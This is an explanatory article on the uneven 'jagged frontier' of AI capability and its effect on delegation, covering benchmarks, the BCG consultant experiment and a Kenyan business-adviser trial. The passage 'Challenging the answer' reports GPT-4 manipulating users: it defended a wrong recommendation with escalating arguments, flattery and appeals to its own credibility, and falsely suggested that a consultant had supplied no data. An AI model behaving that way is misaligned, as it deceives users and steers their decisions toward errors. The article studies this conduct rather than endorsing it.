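# The jagged frontier of AI capability and whether unpredictable failure stops people from delegating to AI

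## What a jagged frontier is, and how unpredictability differs from error

AI systems do some tasks well and fail at others that look just as easy, and the boundary between the two does not follow what people find difficult. Researchers call this uneven boundary the jagged frontier. It matters to anyone deciding which work to delegate. Someone who hires a good accountant can assume that the accountant will also split a restaurant bill correctly, because the two skills go together in people. That inference is unsafe with an AI system, and the user may discover a failure only after acting on the output.

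Delegating a task to an AI system means accepting its output or action without redoing the work. People will probably delegate more as systems make fewer mistakes, but whether they can predict the mistakes may matter more than how many there are.

### Olympiad problems and clock faces

The usual example comes from Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet GPT-5.4 High, the top model at reading analog clocks in March 2026, read only 50.6% of the valid clocks correctly on ClockBench, a test with 180 clock designs, according to the report's chapter *Technical Performance* (2026). People read 90.1% correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6, which then led a popular ranking of chatbots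 by human votes, read 8.9%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models.

The olympiad medallist and the best clock reader are different models, so the contrast describes the state of the art and not any single system. It is also dated. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led the ClockBench leaderboard in September 2026 with 66.7%, against 90.7% for people. When the test appeared a year earlier, the best model scored 13.3%, so the gap has shrunk from about 76 points to 24. Illingworth attributes the improvement to the fact that a clock face has a right answer and developers can produce as many labelled examples as they like. That is plausible, but a 2025 experiment summarised by Stanford HAI gives some reason for doubt, because training on 5,000 synthetic clocks helped models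 with familiar styles but not with distorted dials or thinner hands.

Meanwhile, other gaps have turned up, some within a single model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, gave the same model 522 questions about everyday pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The model answered 53.6% correctly, and people answered 93.1% correctly. With software tools for inspecting the images, the model reached 59.3% on a subset of the questions. The reviewers admitted only questions on which they agreed unanimously, which favours the human score, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

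In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of jagged capability to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation compared with basic perception. They credit the word "jaggedness" to a 2023 study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. VentureBeat (2026) credits "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, a co-author of that study. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the related term "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

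Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also propose a way to measure the thing. People are uneven as well, so they count a model as jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. For each task *i* they express the model's score as a number *z<sub>i</sub>* of human standard deviations above or below the human average, with a cap (three, for instance) in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of those numbers across *N* tasks:

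*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)² ]

In the two-task illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the human baseline in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for a jaggedness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the baseline on the same tasks, for an index of 0.91. The newer model is better on both tests, and its performance is more even across them.

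The index leaves out whether the user knows where the weak spots are. A hammer is bad at opening soup cans, but nobody minds because everybody knows it is. The economist Joshua Gans, who has built a formal model of the problem, makes this point in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*: "the difficulty is that with AI, we don't know which is which".

### Unpredictable, random and systematic failure

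The average error rate is the share of tasks in a given mix that the system gets wrong, so it depends on the mix as much as on the system. GPT-6 Astra's error rate is about 2% if the tasks are FrontierMath problems and about 46% if they are questions about street scenes.

A failure is unpredictable when the user could not have told, before delegating the task, that the AI would fail at it. Predictability therefore depends on the user. A radiologist who has used a piece of software for a year may know exactly which scans it misreads, while a new colleague does not, even though the software's error rate is the same for both.

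Failures can also be random or systematic. A random failure occurs on some runs of a task but not on others. A systematic failure recurs on the same task or the same kind of task, so someone could in principle learn where to expect it.

Repeated runs help to separate random failure from systematic failure. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models interpret scientific images, each model attempts 161 tasks three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 101. Models that solve similar numbers of tasks at least once differ a good deal in how many they solve all three times. If a model solves a task only once or twice, that suggests random failure. Missing it all three times suggests systematic failure, but three runs are thin evidence, because a model that fails a task half the time will still miss all three attempts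 one time in eight.

Failures in everyday visual inference look largely systematic. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and found that when five or more models failed a question, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. On questions about whether an action was physically possible, 62% of failures came from misjudging size or fit.

Systematic errors can still be hard to predict, however. The researchers assigned those causes afterwards, when they knew the right answers, whereas a user would have to notice in advance that a question depends on size. Sometimes failures are easy to anticipate. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 test in which nine models steered a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got a single item of laundry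 into a washing machine. The models had persistent trouble with grasping. The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed only 61 of its 100 scored attempts, but anyone who knows about the grasping problem can guess which tasks accounted for many of the 39 failures.

### One hundred tasks

A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. A user has 100 tasks that they could delegate to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The user gains 1 for each task the agent gets right and loses 20 for each one it gets wrong, because they act on a bad result. A task the user keeps counts as 0.

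| Agent | What the user does | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors, unpredictable | Hands over all 100 tasks | 90 − 200 | −110 |
| 10 errors, all within a recognizable group of 20 tasks | Hands over the other 80 | 80 − 0 | +80 |
| 2 errors, unpredictable | Hands over all 100 tasks | 98 − 40 | +58 |
| 10 errors, unpredictable | Checks all 100 outputs at 0.5 each and discards the wrong ones | 90 − 50 | +40 |

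The first row shows blind delegation, where the user cannot tell good cases from bad and can only hand over everything or nothing. Handing over everything yields −110, so nobody should use the agent without checking its work, even though it is right nine times out of ten.

The break-even error rate for blind delegation depends on the stakes. If the agent errs with probability *p*, a task is worth (1 − *p*) − 20*p* on average, which is zero when *p* = 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a gain *g* and a loss *L*, the break-even rate is *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the loss is 4 instead of 20, the break-even rate rises to 20% and the total for the agent in the first row is 90 − 40 = +50, so unpredictable errors are not much of an obstacle to delegation when the loss from each is small.

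In the second row, the agent makes the same number of errors, but the user can see which tasks are risky and keeps them. Selective delegation means handing over only the tasks on which the system is expected to succeed. The user forgoes ten risky tasks that the agent would have done correctly, but still scores 190 points more than with blind delegation. This score is also higher than that of the agent with only two errors. Even an agent with a single unpredictable error in 100 tasks would score 99 − 20 = +79, one point less than the agent with ten predictable errors.

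A loss can also become a gain without the errors becoming more predictable. Cutting them from ten to two is enough, and so is checking the outputs if the verification cost is low enough. This cost is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether a finished output is right. For the agent in the first row, checking produces a gain as long as it costs less than 0.9 a task. For the agent with two errors, checking at 0.5 a task would reduce the user's gain from +58 to 98 − 50 = +48, so the user does better to let the errors through. It is generous to assume that checking is perfect and its cost is low. The Straits Times points out that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, so the problem may grow as systems become more capable.

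Which remedy works depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If every task has a 10% chance of failing on any given run, independently of the other runs, the user can run each task three times and take the majority answer, which is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. That is below the break-even rate, and the expected result is about +41 before the cost of the extra runs. If the same ten tasks fail on every run, repetition doesn't help and the user still gets −110. A record of past failures would help only in this second case.

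### What a confidence score has to do

A system could also help by reporting how confident it is. Such a report has two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail.

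An agent that gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong could report 90% confidence on every task. It would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination between the tasks it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who already knew the average success rate would still not know which ten tasks to keep rather than delegate.

Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence on the 80 safe tasks and 97% on the 20 risky ones, where it is right half the time. The scores are badly calibrated, but they separate the two groups cleanly, so a user who has learned that tasks scored 97% often fail can delegate only the safe ones and get the full +80. At these stakes, a task is worth delegating when its chance of success exceeds 20/21, or about 95.2%. Both scores are above that threshold, so a user who takes them at face value delegates everything and ends up at −110 again. Discrimination makes it possible to select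 the safe tasks, and calibration lets a new user do so without first learning from failures what the scores mean.

People's confidence can also be a weak guide. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the human participants marked whether they were sure of each answer. They scored 94.1% on the 459 questions where they were sure and 85.7% on the 63 where they were not. That works out to 36 wrong answers, about 27 of which they had marked as sure.

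### Two opposite mistakes

Arithmetic can't show in general whether unpredictable failure limits delegation more than the average error rate does, because the answer depends on the stakes, the effort needed to check the output and the number of errors. The arithmetic also applies only to users who know the error rate and calculate correctly. Real users have to guess from a handful of trials. They may over-delegate, handing over tasks that the system does worse than they would, or under-delegate, keeping tasks that the system would do well enough to be worth handing over.

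Suppose a user tests the agent with ten unpredictable errors on ten of the 100 tasks, picked at random. There is about a one in three chance that all ten outputs are correct. If they are, the user trusts the agent with the other 90 tasks, which contain all ten errors, and loses 120 on them. Another user tests the agent with two errors in the same way. There is about a one in five chance that at least one of the ten outputs is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, the error rate looks like 10%, far above the break-even point, so the user gives up on an agent that would have earned 89 − 20 = +69 on the remaining tasks.

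Even a perfectly informed user cannot avoid under-delegating when failures are unpredictable and checking takes too much work. Refusing an agent that makes ten errors in 100 tasks is the right choice for the batch as a whole, but the user must then do 90 tasks that the agent would have got right.

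## The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Experiments can test whether real users delegate too much or too little to AI. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group worked with business-school researchers to see how access to AI changes what its consultants produce. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that access improved the consultants' work on product development. On a strategy case designed so that the AI would get it wrong, consultants with access recommended the wrong option more often than those without it.

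The results first came out as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal Organization Science published the final version, with some of the numbers changed, in March 2026. Both versions are based on GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, when it was the most capable model on the market, so the study is a better guide to how people behave than to what AI can do now.

### Design

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, and most were early in their careers. Each worked on only one kind of assignment. A group of 385 developed a new product in 18 steps, and the other 373 solved a single case about which brand a company should invest in.

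All the consultants first did a similar assignment without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The product group planned a new drink, and the strategy group advised a chief executive on which sales channel to focus on. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three conditions. Some continued without AI. Others could use GPT-4 through a chat platform that recorded every prompt and reply. The rest could use GPT-4 and also received an overview of effective prompting, with videos and documents.

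The consultants had an incentive to perform well. Those who made an honest effort earned credit towards their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% of performers lost it, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%. The consultants earned nothing extra for speed, and a senior BCG manager confirmed that the time work takes doesn't affect the firm's evaluations as long as it arrives on time.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
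|---|---|---|---|
| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Consultants | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Strategy case** | | | |
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

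### Gains on the product tasks

The product group had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The 18 tasks included brainstorming ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting press-release copy and writing an inspirational memo to employees. In pretests, GPT-4 had produced useful answers to tasks like these from simple prompts.

Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. Their answers were rated about 32% higher in quality, averaged over the two AI groups. The working paper of the same title (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported a quality gain of more than 40%, using two graders per answer rather than the three in the published version.

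These grades are subjective, so fluent prose may just have impressed the graders. To test this, Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for spelling and grammar mistakes, which barely changed the result. They also had design students with footwear experience regrade all 18 tasks without knowing who had used AI. These graders found even larger gains, of 36% with GPT-4 alone and 39% with the overview. The gains shrank to about 12% and 14% when such graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. So the improvement seems real, but its size depends a good deal on what is graded.

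Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants in the lower half by baseline score improved by 31% with AI, compared with 11% for the upper half. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, so some of the difference would probably have appeared without AI. But in a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, high performers improved and low performers did worse.

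The working paper also measured how much of GPT-4's text people kept. For each answer, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the most similar reply in the consultant's chat log and counted the character edits *d* needed to turn one text into the other. They then calculated

retainment = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer text)

A value of 1 means the consultant pasted the reply unchanged. The most common average was about 0.87, which corresponds to changing a few words. On these tasks, consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text generally got higher grades, and those who had seen the prompting overview kept more of it. The researchers warn against treating keeping most of the text as laziness, since a consultant may have refined a reply over many prompts before pasting it.

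### The strategy case

The other group advised Kleding, a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, justified the choice and suggested ways to improve the brand.

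Consultants needed details from the interviews to interpret the spreadsheet correctly. The spreadsheet looked complete, but its numbers alone pointed to the wrong brand. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, it processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. A consultant who checked only its arithmetic would therefore have found no error.

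Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The two AI groups averaged about 65%, a fall of 19 percentage points. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in their abstract that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, which understates the effect, because the relative decline was 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

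The evidence that the prompting overview reduced accuracy is weak. The difference in accuracy between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in eight to ten of every 100 such experiments.

There is better evidence that the overview made people faster. Consultants who had seen it finished almost five minutes before those with GPT-4 alone, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps learning to write better prompts made them more willing to accept the replies. Their extra copying on the product tasks is consistent with that, but better prompts alone could also explain it.

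### Wrong answers that read well

BCG consultants and business students also scored each strategy note for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They did not know which brand was right. Notes written with GPT-4 scored 17.9% higher than notes written without it, and those from the overview group scored 25.1% higher.

The improvement also appeared among consultants who chose the wrong brand. Without AI, notes recommending the wrong brand averaged 5.3 out of 10, and notes recommending the right one averaged 6.0. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 added between 1.4 and 1.8 points to notes with the wrong recommendation, for an average of about 7. These notes therefore tended to score higher than correct ones written without AI.

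This is a problem for a manager who has to judge the note. A well-argued recommendation is usually some evidence that its author understood the material, and among the unaided consultants, the right notes did score higher. That signal becomes misleading when only some of the notes come from people who used AI. To find out which recommendations are right, the manager would have to compare the interviews with the spreadsheet, which is most of the original work.

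It is less clear whether coherence still separates right from wrong notes when everybody uses AI. Only 105 consultants got the case wrong, 20 of them without AI, so the estimates for wrong notes are imprecise. Some of the consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 would probably have solved the case without help, so as a group they may simply be better writers than those who got it wrong on their own.

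### Over-delegation without refusal

The consultants did not have to use GPT-4's answer. If they had all recognized that GPT-4 would get this case wrong, they could have ignored it and been right as often as the group without AI, about 84.5% of the time. The 19-point drop in accuracy therefore came from failing to recognize the bad answer, or from not checking it carefully enough.

The consultants had time to check GPT-4's recommendation, since they could use a full hour and the AI groups stopped after 31 and 26 minutes on average. But checking it properly meant reading the same interviews with the same care as unaided consultants, who needed 38 minutes for the entire case. That would have used up most or all of the seven to 11 minutes that AI saved.

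The incentives may not have been strong enough to make this worthwhile. Across all three conditions, 28% of consultants chose the wrong brand, so that mistake alone could hardly put someone in the bottom 5%. Some consultants who over-delegated may have known the risk and accepted it, rather than been fooled.

About 65% of the AI users chose the correct brand, although the researchers had designed the case to make GPT-4 fail. These consultants must have guided GPT-4 towards the right answer, overruled it or done the analysis themselves. On net, about one consultant in five got the case wrong because they had access to GPT-4.

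The consultants showed almost no sign of under-delegation, but the experiment gave it little chance to appear. Of those with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the setting strongly encouraged people to use it and caution that the results may differ where use is voluntary. Each consultant also had only one AI-assisted assignment, so the experiment could not show whether unpredictable failures on earlier assignments eventually make people stop delegating.

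### How the consultants used GPT-4

The chat logs give some idea of how people ended up with the wrong answer. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, studied the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the strategy case and sorted them into three styles of work. According to a summary in On EdTech (2026), about 60% were "Cyborgs", who went back and forth with GPT-4 at every stage. About 14% were "Centaurs", who used it for selected parts and did the rest themselves. The remaining quarter or so were "Self-Automators", who handed most of the job over to it.

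The working paper describes one consultant who worked in the Centaur style. This consultant analysed the data and chose a brand without help, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts and asked it to draft a memo to the chief executive. Another consultant, who worked in the Cyborg style, asked GPT-4 to edit its own output and then told it to answer as a consultant would.

Centaurs avoided being misled by GPT-4's confident but wrong recommendations, according to Fortune (2026). Cyborgs sometimes accepted a wrong answer even after asking GPT-4 to check its work. Both groups produced more persuasive notes than the Self-Automators.

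The Centaurs delegated some parts of an assignment to GPT-4 and did the rest themselves. GPT-4 improved the writing but worsened the choice of brand, so a consultant who delegated only the writing could get most of the benefit without the loss. To do this, the consultant only needs to suspect that GPT-4 writes better than it analyses, not to know that it will fail on this particular case.

Only about 34 people were Centaurs, and they chose the style themselves, so their results don't show that other people would do better if told to work this way. The Centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with, or more suspicious of AI, and either could explain why they did well. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random to find out whether the style itself helps.

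### Challenging the answer

In a second paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues examined whether questioning the AI helps. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that they followed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers on the Kleding case. When the consultants asked for clarification or objected, GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation, and the defence became more elaborate the more they pushed.

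GPT-4's first replies added statistics and other material in support of the recommendation. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologized, praised the consultant's input and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments, including detailed calculations and appeals to its own credibility. Some replies presented errors as minor. In one, GPT-4 apologized for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had provided no financial data.

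Accounts of the sample differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244 consultants, which is everyone who had GPT-4 for the case. The figures of 72 and 244 are consistent if 72 of the 244 challenged the system. Walsh's total of 4,339 prompts also fits the larger group better, at about 18 per person. For 72 people it would be about 60 each, in sessions that lasted about half an hour. If this reading is right, some 70% of the consultants never seriously challenged GPT-4 in the chat, although they may have checked its answer against the files.

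Questioning GPT-4 in the chat is easy, but it is a poor check because the system that made the mistake also evaluates the objection. It is especially weak against systematic failures. If GPT-4 misses the point in the interviews every time, asking again will produce new arguments for the same brand. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and suggest that companies use separate AI systems to critique the first one's output. This helps only if the second system doesn't make the same mistakes.

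It is unknown how much of the 19-point loss was due to persuasion, because everyone in the AI groups used the same version of GPT-4 and no comparison group received more neutral replies to its objections. These tactics did not persuade the consultants who accepted the first answer without questioning it. The model also dates from 2023, and later models may respond differently to criticism.

### The limits of a single case

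The most serious limitation is that the experiment contains only one task outside the frontier. The researchers revised it over several rounds of pretests until GPT-4 reliably struggled with it. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues say they had difficulty finding a task on which consultants would consistently beat GPT-4, because the model was surprisingly capable. The experiment shows what can happen when a consultant runs into such a task, but not how often consultants run into one.

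Whether to use AI depends heavily on how often cases like Kleding occur. Suppose, as in the earlier 100-task example, that AI help gains 1 on an ordinary task and a wrong answer loses 20. In a case like Kleding, access to AI adds 19 wrong answers per 100 attempts, so it loses 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 per attempt on average. If such cases make up a share *q* of all tasks, AI access is worth (1 − *q*) − 3.8*q* per task, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 21%. A firm should therefore give everyone the tool if one task in 50 resembles the Kleding case, but not if one in three does, unless its staff can tell the cases apart.

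Dell'Acqua and colleagues also point out that the frontier moves, so a new model may be able to do a task that earlier models could not. They report results for the Kleding case only with GPT-4, so their figures don't show whether a current model would still miss the evidence in the interviews. A stronger model might solve that case but fail on a harder one, where consultants could again accept a wrong answer because it seemed plausible.

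The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording the design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance, but they did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. This does not undermine the basic result, because the comparison between consultants with and without AI was randomized. The claim that the two assignments lie on opposite sides of a frontier is weaker, because they also differ in other ways. One consists largely of open-ended writing that graders mark on a scale, while the other requires a decision with one right answer.

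The published article describes no test of whether the consultants could predict GPT-4's failures. Before the experiment, they answered questions about how often they used ChatGPT, how familiar they were with prompting and how much of their work AI could automate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report no questions about which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong or how confident the consultants were in its recommendation. They infer from the consultants' worse performance with AI that the frontier was hard to see.

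That inference is reasonable, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Some consultants may have suspected that the answer was wrong and decided not to spend time on it. Others may have spotted a problem, raised it in the chat and dropped it after reading GPT-4's reply. The working paper says that the consultants who did badly tended to adopt the output blindly, and it cites the retainment measure as evidence. But the retainment analysis covers only the product tasks, where consultants who copied more tended to get better grades. Other researchers have run a more informative test by asking people directly to predict where a model will fail.

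The experiment also can't separate the effect of unpredictable failure from that of error in general. That would have required a group that faced the same wrong answer but knew where to expect it, such as consultants warned that GPT-4 tends to overlook evidence in interviews. If that group's accuracy had returned to 84.5%, unpredictability would have been the cause. If it had stayed near 65%, the cause would have been the effort of checking or the temptation to accept a ready-made answer.

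### Evidence from 106 other experiments

Other studies somewhat weaken the objection that everything depends on one case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

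The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of people and AI tended to show performance losses when making decisions and did better when creating something, such as a text. The BCG consultants showed the same pattern, with better product plans but worse choices of brand. This makes it less likely that the loss was peculiar to the Kleding case.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare people working with AI to whichever does better alone, the human or the AI, while Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare them only to people working without AI. In the meta-analysis, people with AI usually did better than people without it, even when they did worse than the AI alone. On the strategy case, however, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it.

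The two studies are also in some tension. MIT Sloan lists tasks that people do better than AI among those where working together is most likely to improve results. The Kleding case should be one of these, since consultants could usually solve it and GPT-4 could not, yet working together made the results worse. This is possibly because GPT-4 supplies a complete, well-written argument for its answer, which may be harder to overrule than a bare prediction. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note in their working paper that most earlier research dealt with systems that only produce a prediction.

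The meta-analysis also hints at the opposite mistake, delegating too little. If human-AI combinations gain where people are better than the AI, and the average is still negative, the losses must be concentrated where the AI is better. In those experiments, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, presumably because they overruled some answers they should have accepted. The Kleding case could not have shown this mistake.

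Users can usually see in advance whether a task calls for creating or deciding, so they could make the decisions themselves and leave the writing to the AI, as the Centaurs did. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that both kinds of work occur within the same assignment, which makes it hard to anticipate where AI will help. A consultant who kept every decision would have avoided the mistake about Kleding, but would also have had to make all the decisions that an AI system would have got right.

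## Field experiments with Kenyan entrepreneurs and open-source developers

The BCG consultants could not choose their assignment. Outside experiments, people usually decide what to ask an AI system and whether to act on the answer, which gives them a chance to avoid relying on it where it performs badly. Two randomized trials left both decisions to the users. One gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, and the other let experienced programmers use AI tools on their own projects.

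### An adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues report the Kenyan trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*. In 2023 they recruited 640 small-business owners through an online advertisement that did not mention AI. The businesses included farms, food stalls, clothing shops and internet cafés. According to a 2024 working paper with almost the same title, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most earned between $15 and $340 a month.

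The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners free access to an assistant built on GPT-4. An owner sent a question over WhatsApp and received three to five suggestions, each with steps for carrying it out. The owner could reply with a suggestion's number to get more detail. The researchers had instructed the model to avoid expensive or technical solutions, so an owner who needed capital would hear about savings groups rather than venture capital.

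They also told the owners that some of the advice might be incorrect or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement. So the owners knew the assistant made mistakes but had to work out for themselves which suggestions were bad.

The other 318 owners received links to business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect, so they served as a placebo. Hardly any owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their businesses.

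The owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month in three surveys before the trial and four during it. About 97% of them completed every survey. Otis and colleagues combined the four revenue and profit figures into one performance index.

### No average effect, but two opposite ones

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimate in the working paper is 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so a small gain or loss is still possible.

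The researchers also preregistered a comparison of owners above and below the median of earlier performance. The weaker performers did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while the stronger ones did over 15% better.

| | Weaker performers | Stronger performers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the assistant on performance | nearly −10% | over +15% |
| Probability of so large an effect by chance | below 1% | 7% |
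| Asked the assistant something | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent (median) | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Words per answer | 168 | 166 |

The loss is better established than the gain. Otis and colleagues write only that stronger performers "may have benefited", because a gain of that size would turn up by chance in about seven of every 100 such trials. A difference as large as the one between the two groups would turn up by chance in only about one of every 100, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons.

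The researchers compared weaker performers who had the assistant with equally weak performers who did not, so regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern here, though it could in the BCG comparison by baseline score.

A more serious objection is that the results depend on how the researchers measure performance. They registered four versions of their performance index, and the results are weakest with the one that converts revenue and profit to a roughly logarithmic scale. They reply that this conversion exaggerates the importance of businesses reporting zero and gives different answers depending on the unit of currency. That is a good reason to prefer the unconverted figures, though the results would be more reassuring if all four versions agreed.

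The owners also reported their own revenue and profit, so the figures are prone to error and perhaps to bias from owners wanting to please the researchers. Giving guides to the control group should have reduced that bias, and a wish to please would not easily explain why weaker performers reported losses.

### Similar questions and advice, different choices

Weaker performers may have done worse because they asked worse questions, got worse advice from the assistant, or chose the wrong advice to follow. In a February 2024 draft, the researchers thought the questions were the cause, since weaker performers seemed to ask for help with harder tasks. They later dropped this explanation.

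Weaker and stronger performers asked about the same topics in similar proportions, from finance and marketing to crop pests. For the working paper, the researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from the text of an owner's questions whether the owner was a weaker or a stronger performer. It was right 49.2% of the time, while always choosing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. A model trained on the assistant's answers was right 48.2% of the time.

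The weaker performers also did not simply follow more of the advice. Owners were more likely to use a word in describing what they had changed if it had appeared in the assistant's answers, even when the analysis adjusted for the words in their questions. The increase was 2.6 percentage points for weaker performers and 3.4 for stronger ones.

Weaker and stronger performers did make different changes, however. The assistant increased the share of weaker performers who mentioned discounts or advertising by about 12 percentage points, from 41%, but had no clear effect on that share among stronger performers. Stronger performers with the assistant used about a fifth more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific to their business. One internet café owner began to rent out gaming accessories.

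Otis and colleagues conclude that the groups chose different advice to implement. Two of the 281 conversations, both reproduced in the paper, illustrate what this could mean but are not evidence for it. A milk seller from the weaker group asked what else to sell and picked dairy products such as yoghurt and cheese from the assistant's list. The seller later reported that they had no reliable supplier and that customers did not like the new products. A fast-food owner from the stronger group objected to one suggestion after another, saying that unusual dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay and that community events might need too much capital. The fast-food owner was checking the advice against knowledge that the assistant did not have.

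If the explanation is right, the benefit of advice depends on whether people can predict which suggestions will fail, as well as on the average error rate. Suppose three people receive the same suggestions, half of which would raise profit by 10% and half of which would cut it by 10%. The one who picks a suggestion at random gains nothing on average. The one who picks a good suggestion three times in four gains 5% on average, and the one who picks a bad suggestion three times in four loses 5%.

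In this example, an inability to tell good advice from bad doesn't fully explain the weaker performers' loss, since choosing at random would have left them where they were. Either most of the advice was harmful for businesses like theirs, or something drew them to the harmful advice. Discounts and advertisements are easy to start and make sense for almost any shop, so they may have seemed like the safe choice.

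Discounts and advertising are not bad in themselves. Among stronger performers without the assistant, 55% mentioned them, compared with about 53% of weaker performers with it. The losses must therefore come from discounts that did not suit the particular business, or from some other change. The count is also crude, because the researchers searched for words such as "free" and "offer", which would match an owner who offers a new service. They acknowledge that keyword searches introduce some error.

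They compared the advice by topic, length and wording, but did not judge whether each suggestion would have worked for the business that received it. Without that, there is no way to know how many bad suggestions the owners accepted or how many good ones they passed over. The weaker performers' losses look like over-delegation, since on average they would have done as well as the control group if they had ignored the assistant. Under-delegation may have been just as common among the stronger performers, who might have gained more by following more of the good advice.

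The trial also can't separate how well owners chose advice from how well they carried it out. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but stronger performers may have had more skill, more money and better locations. The same idea could succeed in a shop with savings and fail in one without. The researchers checked for effects on management practices, time management, innovation and several other things they had listed in advance, and found no consistent pattern. They think this may be because the assistant tailored its advice to each owner, so no single practice changed for all of them.

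David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes that people need expertise to benefit from AI, according to Columbia Business School. He suggests adding human coaches and says some evidence supports this. General experience with chatbots does not appear to substitute for expertise. About 36% of the owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week, and the researchers found no sign that the assistant affected them differently from the other owners.

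### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

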